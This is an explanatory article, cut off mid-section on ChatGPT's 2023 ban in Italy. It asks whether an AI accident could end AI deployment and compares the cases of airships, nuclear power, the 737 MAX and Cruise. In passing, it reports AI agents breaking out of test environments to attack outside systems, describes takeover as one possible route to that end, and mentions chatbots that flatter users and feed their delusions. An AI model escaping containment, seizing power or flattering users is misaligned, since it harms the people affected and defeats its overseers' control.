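# Could advanced AI fail catastrophically and end its own deployment?

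## What it would mean for AI to end its own deployment

Artificial intelligence (AI) today mostly means software that developers train rather than write line by line. They run a learning procedure on enormous amounts of text, images and other data to produce a program that can hold a conversation, write computer code or draft a contract. AI became a mass product after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By October 2025, more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

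Some of the scientists who founded the field of AI expect the technology to cause a disaster soon. Some also think a disaster could end its commercial sale and public use. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other. Cars kill more than a million people a year and remain on sale. A technology can also disappear without any accident because customers or investors lose interest in it.

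AI would end its own deployment if it failed in some way and people stopped using it because of the failure. The AI system would not have to decide anything. The people who stop its use might be regulators, company directors, customers or the investors who pay for the data centres.

### The systems and their uses

The program behind ChatGPT is a large language model, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for using them to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. In training, the developer feeds in text, compares each prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjusts the numbers to make that word slightly more likely. The developer repeats this over trillions of words, then adds further rounds that reward helpful answers and correctly solved problems. The finished model is a file, and producing it can take months and tens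 of thousands of specialised chips.

Deployment is the use of that file, by customers or by the company that made it, for purposes other than developing it. Training and deployment can stop separately. If OpenAI stopped all training tomorrow, ChatGPT would keep answering questions with its current model. If OpenAI closed ChatGPT to the public, it could still train the next model, and its engineers could still use the current one to write code. To understand a headline about an AI company "pausing", readers therefore need to know whether the company has paused training, deployment or both.

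A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude families have all included frontier models. A ban on new frontier models would leave last year's models in service, and these already do a lot of what customers pay for.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. The model produces an instruction, an ordinary program executes it and returns the result to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats. An agent can therefore delete a file or send money by mistake without anyone acting on its output, whereas a person would have to read a chatbot's mistake and act on it first.

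Most frontier models run on their makers' servers, and the makers can switch them off. But the maker of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and no company can recall those copies. Governments could probably police large training runs, which need big, conspicuous data centres. Running a downloaded model takes far less equipment, so even a severe ban would leave some AI in use.

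### Three levels of ending

The mildest ending is a withdrawal, the temporary or permanent removal of one product or model from use. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority, while users elsewhere kept their access. Withdrawals cause fairly little disruption because a company can go back to an older model and its customers can switch to a competitor.

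A company could go further and stop its frontier work. It would no longer train or release its most capable models, though it would usually keep selling the ones it has. Its rivals would keep working and may take the lead. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) summarised Anthropic's competitive case for continuing as the argument that the company should press on in case China gets there first. Whether or not that argument is right, it gives reason to expect that a company that stops alone will face pressure to start again.

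In an industry-wide halt, all major developers stop developing or using advanced AI, either by law or in effect. A halt by law would need action by the government of every country with a major developer, including at least the United States and China. A halt in effect would happen without a ban if customers cancelled, insurers refused cover and lenders called in their loans, because the developers could not afford to continue.

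AI would end its own deployment only if its use, as opposed to its development, halted across the industry. Many separate withdrawals would not amount to such a halt, just as many car recalls do not end driving. The exception would be a fault shared by every major model. This is possible because the big developers use broadly similar methods, and if one company withdrew its models over such a fault, the others could have to do the same.

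The claim also needs a deadline, or nothing could ever count against it. "A short time" here means up to the end of 2028.

### How it could happen

There are at least six routes to an ending, and they have less in common than the word "disaster" suggests.

- Accident and backlash: an AI product fails, people die or lose a great deal, and the public or its regulators turn against the technology.
- Attack: criminals, a hostile state or agents acting outside their instructions use AI to disable something that everyone depends on, and governments clamp down.
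- Takeover: AI systems come to hold power that humans can no longer take back, so that deployment stops being a human decision even though the systems keep running.
- Technical decay: developers train new models on the output of old ones until quality and variety drain away, a process called model collapse.
- Loss of funding: investors stop paying for an industry whose spending already looked like a bubble to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in *When it all comes crashing down* (2025).
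- Stalled progress: the models stop improving, the promises go unmet, and money and interest shrink as they did in the "AI winters" of earlier decades.

Decay, a bust or a stall could end AI deployment without any dramatic event. An accident or attack would end it only if people established that AI caused the harm and someone with the authority to stop deployment did so. A takeover is different because, by the time anyone had proof, there might be nobody left who could act on it.

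### Wooldridge and the Hindenburg

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, has given the clearest statement that an accident could end the use of AI. He told The Guardian in February 2026 that AI faces a real risk of a moment like the Hindenburg disaster of 1937, when a German airship burned while landing in New Jersey. Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* quotes him as saying that the fire destroyed interest in airships worldwide and that they were "a dead technology from that point on".

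The possible failures Wooldridge suggested include a deadly software update for self-driving cars and a bad decision by AI that brings down a major company. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) added an AI-driven breach of airline systems and reported his prediction that one of these failures will happen, which goes further than what he told The Guardian. He predicts the accident but says only that it risks killing the technology, and he gave no date for either.

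Michael Wooldridge's argument starts with competition, which pushes companies to sell a promising technology before they have tested it as thoroughly as anyone would like. It also depends on how language models work. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) recounts his contrast between these models, which work mainly by matching patterns across vast datasets, and "algorithmic intelligence", in which a computer works out a precise answer to a well-defined problem. An engineer can check an algorithmic program against its specification, but a thousand good answers from a language model are only weak evidence that the next one will be good. Many researchers think "pattern matching" undersells the newest systems, which also learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. But even a system far more capable than the phrase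 implies can fail without warning, and his argument depends only on such failures.

According to Hertford College, Wooldridge emphasised that the lecture was not a critique of AI, and he called current systems "quite marvellously weird".

The comparison with the Hindenburg is imperfect because AI systems have less in common than hydrogen airships did. The Hindenburg's fatal flaw was its hydrogen, and any other airship full of hydrogen had the same flaw, so the public could learn something about the whole class from one fire. The software that steers a car differs a good deal from the software that drafts an email. An office worker might learn nothing about her chatbot from a fatal update to one carmaker's fleet, and she would probably blame the carmaker. Of Wooldridge's examples, the car update still comes closest to the Hindenburg, because a company can send the same fault to thousands of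 vehicles at once and the deaths would be on film. The ruined company looks like the weakest example, because firms collapse after bad human decisions all the time and people don't give up on management as a result.

One harm is already widespread without ending AI's deployment. In Landymore's account, Wooldridge worries most about chatbots that flatter users and feed their delusions. OpenAI has disclosed that more than half a million people a week have ChatGPT conversations that show signs of psychosis. That is well under a tenth of one per cent of its 800 million weekly users, and the signs do not prove that the chatbot caused psychosis. Still, half a million is a lot of people, and ChatGPT stayed on sale. Whether AI has a Hindenburg moment may depend less on how many people are harmed than on whether they are harmed all at once and in public.

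### Hinton and Chernobyl

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, which underlie all of these models. He left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. In early November 2026 he told The Guardian, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," as quoted in NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*.

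Hinton's Chernobyl comparison referred to failures of the power supply or the financial system, not a nuclear accident, but reports of his prediction differ a little. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) described a single chain of events in which an AI-powered attack on electricity generation causes a massive brownout (a drop in supply, short of a total blackout), which then brings down the financial system or the grid. *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (EconoTimes, 2026) described two separate scenarios, a brownout and an incident that disables the financial system for a week. *На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль*, from the Ukrainian agency UNIAN, also presented them as alternatives. Hinton probably meant separate scenarios, which makes his forecast easier to fulfil because either event would be enough.

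His evidence is a run of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI and other companies broke out of their test environments and attacked outside computer systems. The Romanian outlet Mediafax reported in *Un laureat Nobel avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea provoca un „Cernobîl digital”* that he likened some of them to the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in the United States and took them as warning signs. The incidents show that agents can break into systems their developers never meant them to touch. Blacking out a region or shutting the banks for a week is much harder, and expertise in neural networks doesn't extend to how grids and payment systems fail or recover. The forecast is best read as an informed hunch, though anyone can check it at the end of 2027.

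The aftermath Hinton expects is quite unlike the fate of the airship. "We could recover from it," he told The Guardian, and he hoped the shock would make world leaders "other than Trump" pay attention. A blackout would stop any AI service whose data centres lost power, but only until the power returned. The lasting effect Hinton wants is political. According to Mediafax, he is calling for stricter international rules, with compulsory testing and independent evaluation before release, on the model of drug approval. Such rules would keep some AI systems off the market and delay others, as drug regulators do with medicines, but would not end AI deployment altogether.

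Hinton is much more pessimistic about the longer run. When Kennedy asked him later in November whether AI might exterminate mankind, he said there was "a significant chance of that", and he wants to slow development. This fits with his hopes for a Chernobyl, since a disaster that people can recover from might frighten governments into preventing an irreversible one.

### Where the two forecasts part

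Wooldridge's and Hinton's predictions sound similar but differ in most respects. Wooldridge, who has called chatbots "glorified spreadsheets", worries about AI that is too unreliable for the jobs companies give it. Hinton worries about AI that is already good enough at hacking to take down a power station, whether it acts by itself or criminals use it. Better engineering would ease Wooldridge's problem but could make Hinton's worse if it improved AI's skill at attack.

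The airship comparison and Hinton's view also differ on who would react. In the airship comparison, the public stops trusting AI and demand falls until the business withers, which would in effect be a halt. Hinton is counting on governments, and the rules he asks for would leave most AI in use. The companies have reason to fear both. UNIAN, citing the American outlet Axios, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are already preparing for a first AI disaster that leads to hard limits on the technology.

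A large blackout caused by AI in 2027, followed by new safety laws and a return to business, would prove Hinton right but count against the idea that AI is about to end its own deployment. Wooldridge's fear would come true by the end of 2028 only if hundreds of millions of people gave up the AI they now use every week, and the companies that have invested heavily in supplying it failed to win them back.

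## Airships and nuclear power after their accidents

Most countries had given up on large airships before the 1937 fire, so Wooldridge's assumption that the fire ended their use is not quite accurate. Nuclear power stopped in some places after an accident but kept growing in others, so Hinton's assumption that the world suffered a nuclear disaster and recovered is not quite accurate either.

### How the airship ended

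The Hindenburg caught fire on 6 May 1937 while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, after a flight from Frankfurt. Of the 97 people aboard, 62 survived and 35 died. The fire also killed a man on the ground.

Two earlier crashes killed more people. The British airship R101 crashed in northern France in October 1930, on its way to India, killing 48 of the 54 people aboard. Britain then scrapped its other large airship and ended its airship program. In April 1933 the US Navy's Akron crashed in a storm off New Jersey, killing 73 of the 76 people aboard. The Akron was filled with helium, which doesn't burn, so hydrogen was clearly not the only problem. Large airships were also fragile in bad weather.

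By the time the Hindenburg burned, Germany was nearly alone in still pursuing huge airships. Time's *Helium to Germany*, published within about a year of the fire, listed Britain, France, Italy and the United States as countries that had abandoned them, and reported that Germany had lost 32 of its 120 Zeppelins in accidents.

The Germans still meant to continue. Hugo Eckener, technical chief of the Zeppelin company, decided he had to have helium. His company continued work on the Hindenburg's sister ship, the LZ 130, and began another Zeppelin with room for twice as many passengers. But the United States had a monopoly on helium. According to Takshashila Institution's *US helium export ban and the Hindenburg disaster* (2025), a 1927 law had declared the gas a strategic resource and effectively banned its export, which is why the Hindenburg used hydrogen.

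For a few months after the fire, it looked as if Germany would get its helium. Less than three weeks after the crash, President Roosevelt's *Recommendation on a Policy for Helium Export* (1937) endorsed advice from five cabinet secretaries, who noted that American reserves would last for many years. Congress then authorised sales, provided all six members of a government board agreed to each one. In the spring of 1938, just after Germany annexed Austria, the interior secretary, Harold Ickes, refused, arguing that the quantity Germany wanted was of military importance. The other five members disagreed with him, according to *Helium Gas*, a wire report of 11 May 1938 preserved by Papers Past, but Roosevelt said the law gave him no power to overrule Ickes. Eckener said he did not see how the Zeppelin service could go on.

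The company filled the LZ 130 with hydrogen after all and flew it in September 1938, but it never carried a paying passenger. In June 1939 Pan American Airways began taking passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat, in roughly half the time an airship needed. After war broke out in September, the Germans scrapped their last Zeppelins for the metal.

The Hindenburg fire ended passenger service by airship, and without it Germany would probably have kept selling tickets until the war. Airships are very unlikely to have had a future after that. They were slow and few, and a faster rival arrived two years after the fire. The fire probably hastened an end that aeroplanes would soon have caused anyway.

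### Three Mile Island and the missing orders

On 28 March 1979, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and a relief valve stuck open. The control panel did not show the operators that the valve was open, so they cut back the emergency cooling water while the reactor was losing coolant. About half the core melted, but very little radiation escaped. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) puts the average dose to people living nearby at less than two days of natural background radiation.

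In the popular account, American nuclear power began to die that day. The figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* do not fit that account. Here are selected years:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors operable at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
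| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 112 |

Reactor orders collapsed in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident. American utilities eventually cancelled 124 reactors, 53 of them by the end of 1978.

Koomey and Nathan Hultman, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, blame nuclear power's decline mainly on economics. Electricity demand had grown by about 7 per cent a year through the 1960s, and utilities ordered reactors assuming this would continue. After the oil shock of 1973, growth fell to around 3 per cent. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35 per cent more. Interest rates then rose to about 20 per cent, which is ruinous for anyone who must borrow for years before selling any electricity. Koomey and Hultman also point out that reactor costs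 climbed in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

Poberejsky and Gex disagree. Using synthetic control, a method that combines data from other countries, they estimate that without the accident the United States would have built about 200 more reactors than it has today. That number is hard to believe, because completing all 71 reactors that utilities cancelled from 1979 onwards would have supplied only about a third of them. The rest would have had to come from new orders, which utilities had almost stopped placing. The method also cannot separate the effect of the accident from the effects of other things that happened only in America at around the same time, such as a 1978 law that opened the electricity market to independent producers.

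Still, their paper includes one fact that Koomey's account does not fully explain. Utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the accident. Abandoning a half-built plant costs far more than canceling an order. Overcapacity and interest rates must explain some of this, but the stricter rules that followed the accident also raised costs and caused delays. The accident probably made an existing slump deeper and longer.

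Nuclear power, by contrast, kept growing. The United States had 69 operable reactors at the end of 1979 and 112 at the end of 1990, because utilities finished many of the plants they had already begun. Nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 11 to 19 per cent over the same period. Even the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and, according to Physics Today, ran until 2019. In 2024 its owner agreed to reopen it and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centres.

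After an equivalent accident in AI, developers would be unable or unwilling to train new frontier models for decades, while more and more people used the old ones. That would change the industry drastically, but it would not end deployment.

### What Chernobyl changed

The Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 was far worse. Operators in Soviet Ukraine were running a test on a reactor whose design made it unstable at low power. They had withdrawn nearly all the control rods, the power surged, and the reactor blew apart. The reactor had no proper containment building, and radioactive material spread over much of Europe. The authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in the first weeks.

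Countries reacted very differently. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country closed all four of its plants. Finland shelved its plans for a new reactor but was building one again by 2005. Ukraine kept running other reactors at the Chernobyl site until 2000, and a Kennan Institute blog post put nuclear power's share of the country's electricity at more than half. Sweden decided after Three Mile Island to close all its reactors by 2010, but it still runs six.

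*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) estimated the worldwide effect of accidents on reactor construction, using data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. Its model predicted the capacity of the reactors each country started building in a given year from whether the country was still under the influence of an accident, controlling for the previous year's starts, the previous year's energy use, and fixed differences between countries. Three Mile Island had no detectable effect worldwide. Chernobyl had a large negative effect, with a coefficient of −0.82.

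Because the model uses logarithms, the coefficient of −0.82 implies that construction starts ran at about 44 per cent of the level they would have reached without Chernobyl (e to the power of −0.82 is 0.44). The figure is 58 per cent when the model also allows for a general downward trend over time. Csereklyei reads the coefficient without converting it, as meaning that countries would have started 82 per cent more capacity without the accident. Even the converted figures are imprecise, because most countries start no reactors in most years and zero has no logarithm, so Csereklyei added one megawatt to every entry. Csereklyei also chose the duration of each country's reaction by finding the best fit, then tested the effect on the same data, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

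The effect also wore off in some places. It ended in China by 1995, in India by 1999 and in South Korea by 2005. Japan showed no negative effect. In Belgium, Germany and several other countries, the effect lasted through the end of the data. Csereklyei found a similar pattern in France but doubted that Chernobyl caused it, because France already got about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and had little need for more.

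In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) instead counted operating reactors in 34 countries. After Chernobyl, yearly growth in the average country's reactor count fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors, depending on the model. The fall was 0.7 to 1.2 in democracies and 0 to 0.3 in the other countries.

These estimates probably overstate Chernobyl's effect. In the United States, a reactor that started up in 1988 had been ordered at least ten years earlier, and no utility had ordered one since 1978. The American fleet, the largest in the world, was therefore going to stop growing by about 1990 with or without Chernobyl. Every country also learned of the accident at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and the estimates include the effect of anything else that discouraged nuclear power after 1986, such as cheap gas. Csereklyei's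 figures avoid the first problem because construction starts respond much sooner. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect, and it seems safe to say that Chernobyl substantially slowed reactor building in many countries.

Makarin and colleagues also suggest why democracies reacted more. After Chernobyl, American politicians who received money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, and British members of parliament sponsored by mining unions gave more speeches against it. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the study, found a sharper slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, where a competing industry could benefit from the public's fear. Lobbying could explain this, or it could simply be easier to give up reactors when there is plenty of coal.

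### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and destroyed the backup generators that powered its cooling systems, and three reactor cores melted down.

Germany's government cancelled plans to extend the lives of its reactors three days after the tsunami, and three months later it committed to closing all of them by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023. This is close to a clear case of an accident ending a technology in a country, but after Fukushima the government returned to a policy that already had a large political following. Germany had first decided to leave nuclear power in 2000, and Angela Merkel's government had reversed that decision only in 2010.

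Japan is the closest thing on record to a sudden national halt in nuclear power. Its 54 reactors supplied 29.2 per cent of its electricity in 2010. According to Power Magazine, the share fell to 18.1 per cent in 2011. Most of the reactors closed one by one rather than under a single order. Japanese law required each to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident, national and local politicians would not let them restart. The last one went offline in May 2012. Two reactors later ran for a little over a year, and then Japan had no nuclear power from September 2013 until August 2015.

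Power companies kept electricity flowing by burning imported gas, oil and coal instead, at great expense. The halt was temporary, but at the end of 2024, 13 years after the accident, Japan had restarted 14 reactors and most of the old fleet was still not running. Buckton (2026), in *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*, names Japan among the Asian countries that are expanding or reviving their nuclear programmes.

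Nuclear power has just about recovered worldwide. Reactors generated 2,660 terawatt-hours in 2006, a record that stood until 2024, when output reached 2,667, according to World Nuclear News' *Record-breaking year for nuclear electricity generation*. The World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* gives 2,702 for 2025. The association represents the industry, but its critics don't dispute the record. They point out that electricity generation from other sources grew faster. pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025) reported that nuclear power's share of the world's electricity, about 9 per cent, was its lowest in four decades.

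About 70 nuclear reactors are under construction, according to Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026). If an accident affects AI the way Chernobyl affected nuclear power, AI will lose years of growth and some countries will drop it, but it will still be in use forty years later.

### The 737 MAX

The aviation industry, by contrast, hardly suffered after a much deadlier failure than the Hindenburg. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a single faulty sensor gave a false reading to a program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

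Regulators around the world grounded the model within days of the second crash. The American regulator cleared it to fly again in November 2020, about 20 months later. By then Boeing had changed the program to compare readings from two sensors, and pilots had to complete new training. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in mid-air, and the regulator grounded many aircraft of that version for about three weeks.

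Worldwide passenger numbers rose in 2019 even though the MAX was grounded for most of the year, because airlines had thousands of other aircraft. Few airlines could have switched from Boeing to Airbus, its only large rival, because Airbus had a waiting list several years long. Investigators could say exactly what had gone wrong, and Boeing could fix it. Eckener also knew how to make his airships less flammable, but he couldn't buy the helium he needed.

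### When an accident ends a technology

Six conditions seem to separate technologies whose deployment stopped after accidents from those whose deployment continued. These conditions come from only a handful of cases whose outcomes are already known, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a general rule.

| Condition | Airships after 1937 | Nuclear power in Italy and Germany | Aviation after the 737 MAX |
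|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute is ready | Yes: liners, then aeroplanes | Yes: other fuels and imports | No, for long journeys |
| There are few, visible sites | Yes | Yes | No: thousands of aircraft |
| Operation needs official permission | Yes, in effect, for helium | Yes | Yes |
| Finances are weak | Yes | Only for new plants | No, for the industry |
| No state is determined to continue | No: Germany was | Yes | No |
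| No repair is available | Yes, without helium | Disputed | No |

The need for official permission cannot by itself determine whether a technology survives an accident, because regulators have as much power over aircraft as over reactors. They used that power to ground one Boeing model until the company had fixed it. Whether a substitute is available matters more. Italy and Germany could close their reactors because they had other ways to make electricity, and Japan's politicians could resist restarting theirs for years because the country could import fuel.

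The substitute for AI is the way people worked before 2022. Offices wrote their own reports and programmers wrote their own code, and most of them could do so again, more slowly. The condition that a substitute exists therefore holds today, but it will weaken as companies cut staff, stop training beginners and build products that cannot work without a model.

AI depends on big data centres, which makes its sites more like those of nuclear power than those of aviation. Open-weight models are the exception.

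AI needs much less government permission than reactors or aircraft do. China requires chatbots to pass an official review before they open to the public, but American law does not require a developer to get a federal licence before releasing a model. Japan's reactors had to stop regularly, so politicians could bring about a shutdown by withholding permission to restart. Chatbots have no compulsory yearly stop, so a government that wanted one off would have to order it off, defend the order in court and face complaints from its users.

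Weak finances may be the condition that best fits AI. Developers are building data centres based on forecasts of demand, much as American utilities ordered reactors because they assumed 7 per cent growth. If the forecasts are too high, an accident could happen when the industry is already cancelling projects, and people might later blame the accident for the whole decline, as many did after Three Mile Island.

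AI models are harder to repair than aircraft. Boeing's engineers could find and rewrite the faulty logic in MCAS, but usually nobody can identify the part of a language model that caused a particular bad decision. Developers can retrain the model, add filters and test it again, but they cannot show, as an aircraft maker can, that the fault is gone. Regulators might therefore keep a model out of service after a deadly accident for longer than they grounded the 737 MAX. However, the option of returning to an older model removes much of the pressure for a wider ban.

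Governments' attitude toward AI is the biggest obstacle to an accident ending its deployment. Italy could give up its reactors on its own, and it kept importing electricity from France, much of it nuclear. When reactor construction slowed in the West, other countries kept building, and Russia became the leading exporter of reactors. The United States and China both treat AI as a source of national power, and each would have reason to fear that the other would continue using it after an accident. An AI disaster in the United States might end some uses of AI there and leave Chinese developers with more customers.

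Germany's airships show that determination is not always enough. They needed helium, but a rival, the United States, controlled the supply, and Eckener's only alternative was hydrogen. AI's nearest equivalent to helium is the advanced chip. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, but Chinese developers have kept releasing capable models using the chips they could buy or make at home.

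## AI services already taken out of use: Cruise, ChatGPT in Italy and Claude Fable 5

Three withdrawals since 2023 are closer comparisons for AI than airships and reactors, because in each case people lost an AI service they were using as a result of a government order. The robotaxi company Cruise never again carried passengers without a driver. ChatGPT returned to Italy after about four weeks, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 returned after less than three.

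### The Cruise accident

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. It had permission from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate the cars without a safety driver, and from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. The company was already on poor terms with the city because its cars blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. In August 2023, a week after the commission approved an expansion of the paid service, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the DMV asked the company to scale back.

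At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. Cruise later hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash that followed, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's conduct. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their reports into one timeline. In the shortened version below, time zero is when the Cruise car hit a pedestrian.

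| Seconds | On the road | In the Cruise car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman enters the crosswalk beyond the junction, against the signal | It predicts that she will be out of the way in time, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | She has crossed the Cruise car's lane and is in the Nissan's path | Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan meet, but it does not consider a collision between them |
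| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | A camera records the impact, and the car holds its speed |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead | It does not brake |
| −0.25 | | It sends the first braking command |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her | It registers a side impact |
| 1.8 | The car stops with the woman underneath | A twentieth of a second later, it begins to pull over |
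| 8.8 | The car stops for good after dragging her about 20 feet | It has reacted to a slipping wheel and has not recognised the woman |

The woman survived with serious injuries. The Nissan's driver, who had caused the first collision, fled. When Cruise published the two firms' findings in January 2024, it described the second collision as unavoidable, but Exponent's figures don't support that. Koopman points out that Cruise's car would have missed the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

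The worst error came after the impact. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after some collisions and to pull over to the side of the road after others. The woman was so close to the car that its body partly hid her from its laser sensors, and the software classified the frontal collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. A mapping error contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere to pull over to. One camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. If the wheel had not begun to slip, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

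Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a human driver before the system met a situation its designers had not prepared it for, which is the kind of failure Wooldridge worries about.

### What Cruise left out

Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within seconds and saw it pulling over. Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco did not work out what had happened until early the next morning. By the time staff met officials from the mayor's office, the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator) later that day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging.

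Nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud in those meetings. After interviewing 88 employees and contractors, Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the whole accident and had planned to let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with press reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They kept telling journalists about the Nissan and didn't correct their own incomplete account.

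The DMV gave a harsher account when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It alleged that the video had ended at the car's first stop and that officials had learned about the dragging from another agency. Its two main grounds for the suspension were that the cars were not safe enough for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had meant to deceive the regulators, and called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the law firm represented both GM and Cruise and had written almost nothing about dealings between them. The finding on intent also became harder to defend in November 2024, when Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. The report, a written account to NHTSA, had left out the dragging. Cruise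 agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. NHTSA had already imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million, and the Public Utilities Commission had imposed one of $112,500.

### How a suspension became a closure

The DMV's order covered driverless cars in California. Within days Cruise stopped its driverless service in every other city, and it later took its human-driven cars off the road as well. It corrected the collision software and filed a recall in November. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and then laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

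Cruise spent much of 2024 trying to return to service, first with human-driven cars in Phoenix and then with supervised self-driving cars in a few cities. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. It moved the remaining work into driver assistance for ordinary cars. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of what GM had spent on the business.

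California had not required this outcome. Its suspension had no fixed end, but Cruise could have applied to get its permits back. It is hard to know how much the accident influenced GM's decision fourteen months later. A robotaxi company loses money until its fleet is large, and GM might have stopped covering the losses anyway. But because of the accident, Cruise spent more than a year paying thousands of people while selling almost no rides, and by the end of that time its main rival was far ahead.

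### Waymo and Uber

That rival was Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. The DMV left Waymo's permits in place, and Waymo kept operating in San Francisco while Cruise's cars were off the road. Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. By February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 a week across six American metropolitan areas, and it had just raised another $16 billion. Robotaxis did not disappear as airships had, because passengers and regulators treated the accident as a problem with Cruise, not with robotaxis in general.

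Waymo has had accidents and recalls of its own. In December 2025 it announced a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said it contacted NHTSA the same day. The agency opened an investigation, and the service continued. The child's injuries were much less serious than those of the woman in San Francisco, so the comparison can't prove that candour kept Waymo's service running, though candour can't have harmed the company.

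On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, which it needed to predict her path. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, to reduce false alarms. The safety operator, whose job was to catch such errors, was looking at her phone.

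Arizona's governor suspended Uber's self-driving tests in the state, and Uber stopped its tests elsewhere. Nine months later, it resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh. Uber sold its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, in December 2020, during a pandemic that had badly hurt its main business. It has since offered customers rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta.

Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit both got cars back on the road after their accidents, but their owners later stopped funding them. GM's main income came from selling cars and Uber's from ride-hailing, so either company could give up self-driving research without losing its main business.

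### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the payment details of a small share of subscribers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry because of press reports about the bug, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March, it issued an urgent order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT can hardly operate without processing its users' data, so OpenAI blocked it there.

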